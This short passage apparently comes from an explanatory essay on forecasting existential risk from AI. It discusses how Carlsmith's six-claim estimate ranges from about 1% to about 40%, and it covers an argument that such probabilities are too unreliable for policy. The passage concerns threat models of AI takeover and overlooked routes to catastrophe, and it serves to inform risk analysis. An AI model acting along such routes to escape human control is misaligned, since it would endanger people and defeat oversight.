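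Other uncertainties may matter more than a missing route. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his six claims, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, a much wider range than the 10% to 23% in the invented example. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on such forecasts at all. A government that accepted this would still have to decide which systems to protect and which warning signs to look for, and leaving out a route can affect those decisions even when nobody can say how much risk that route adds.
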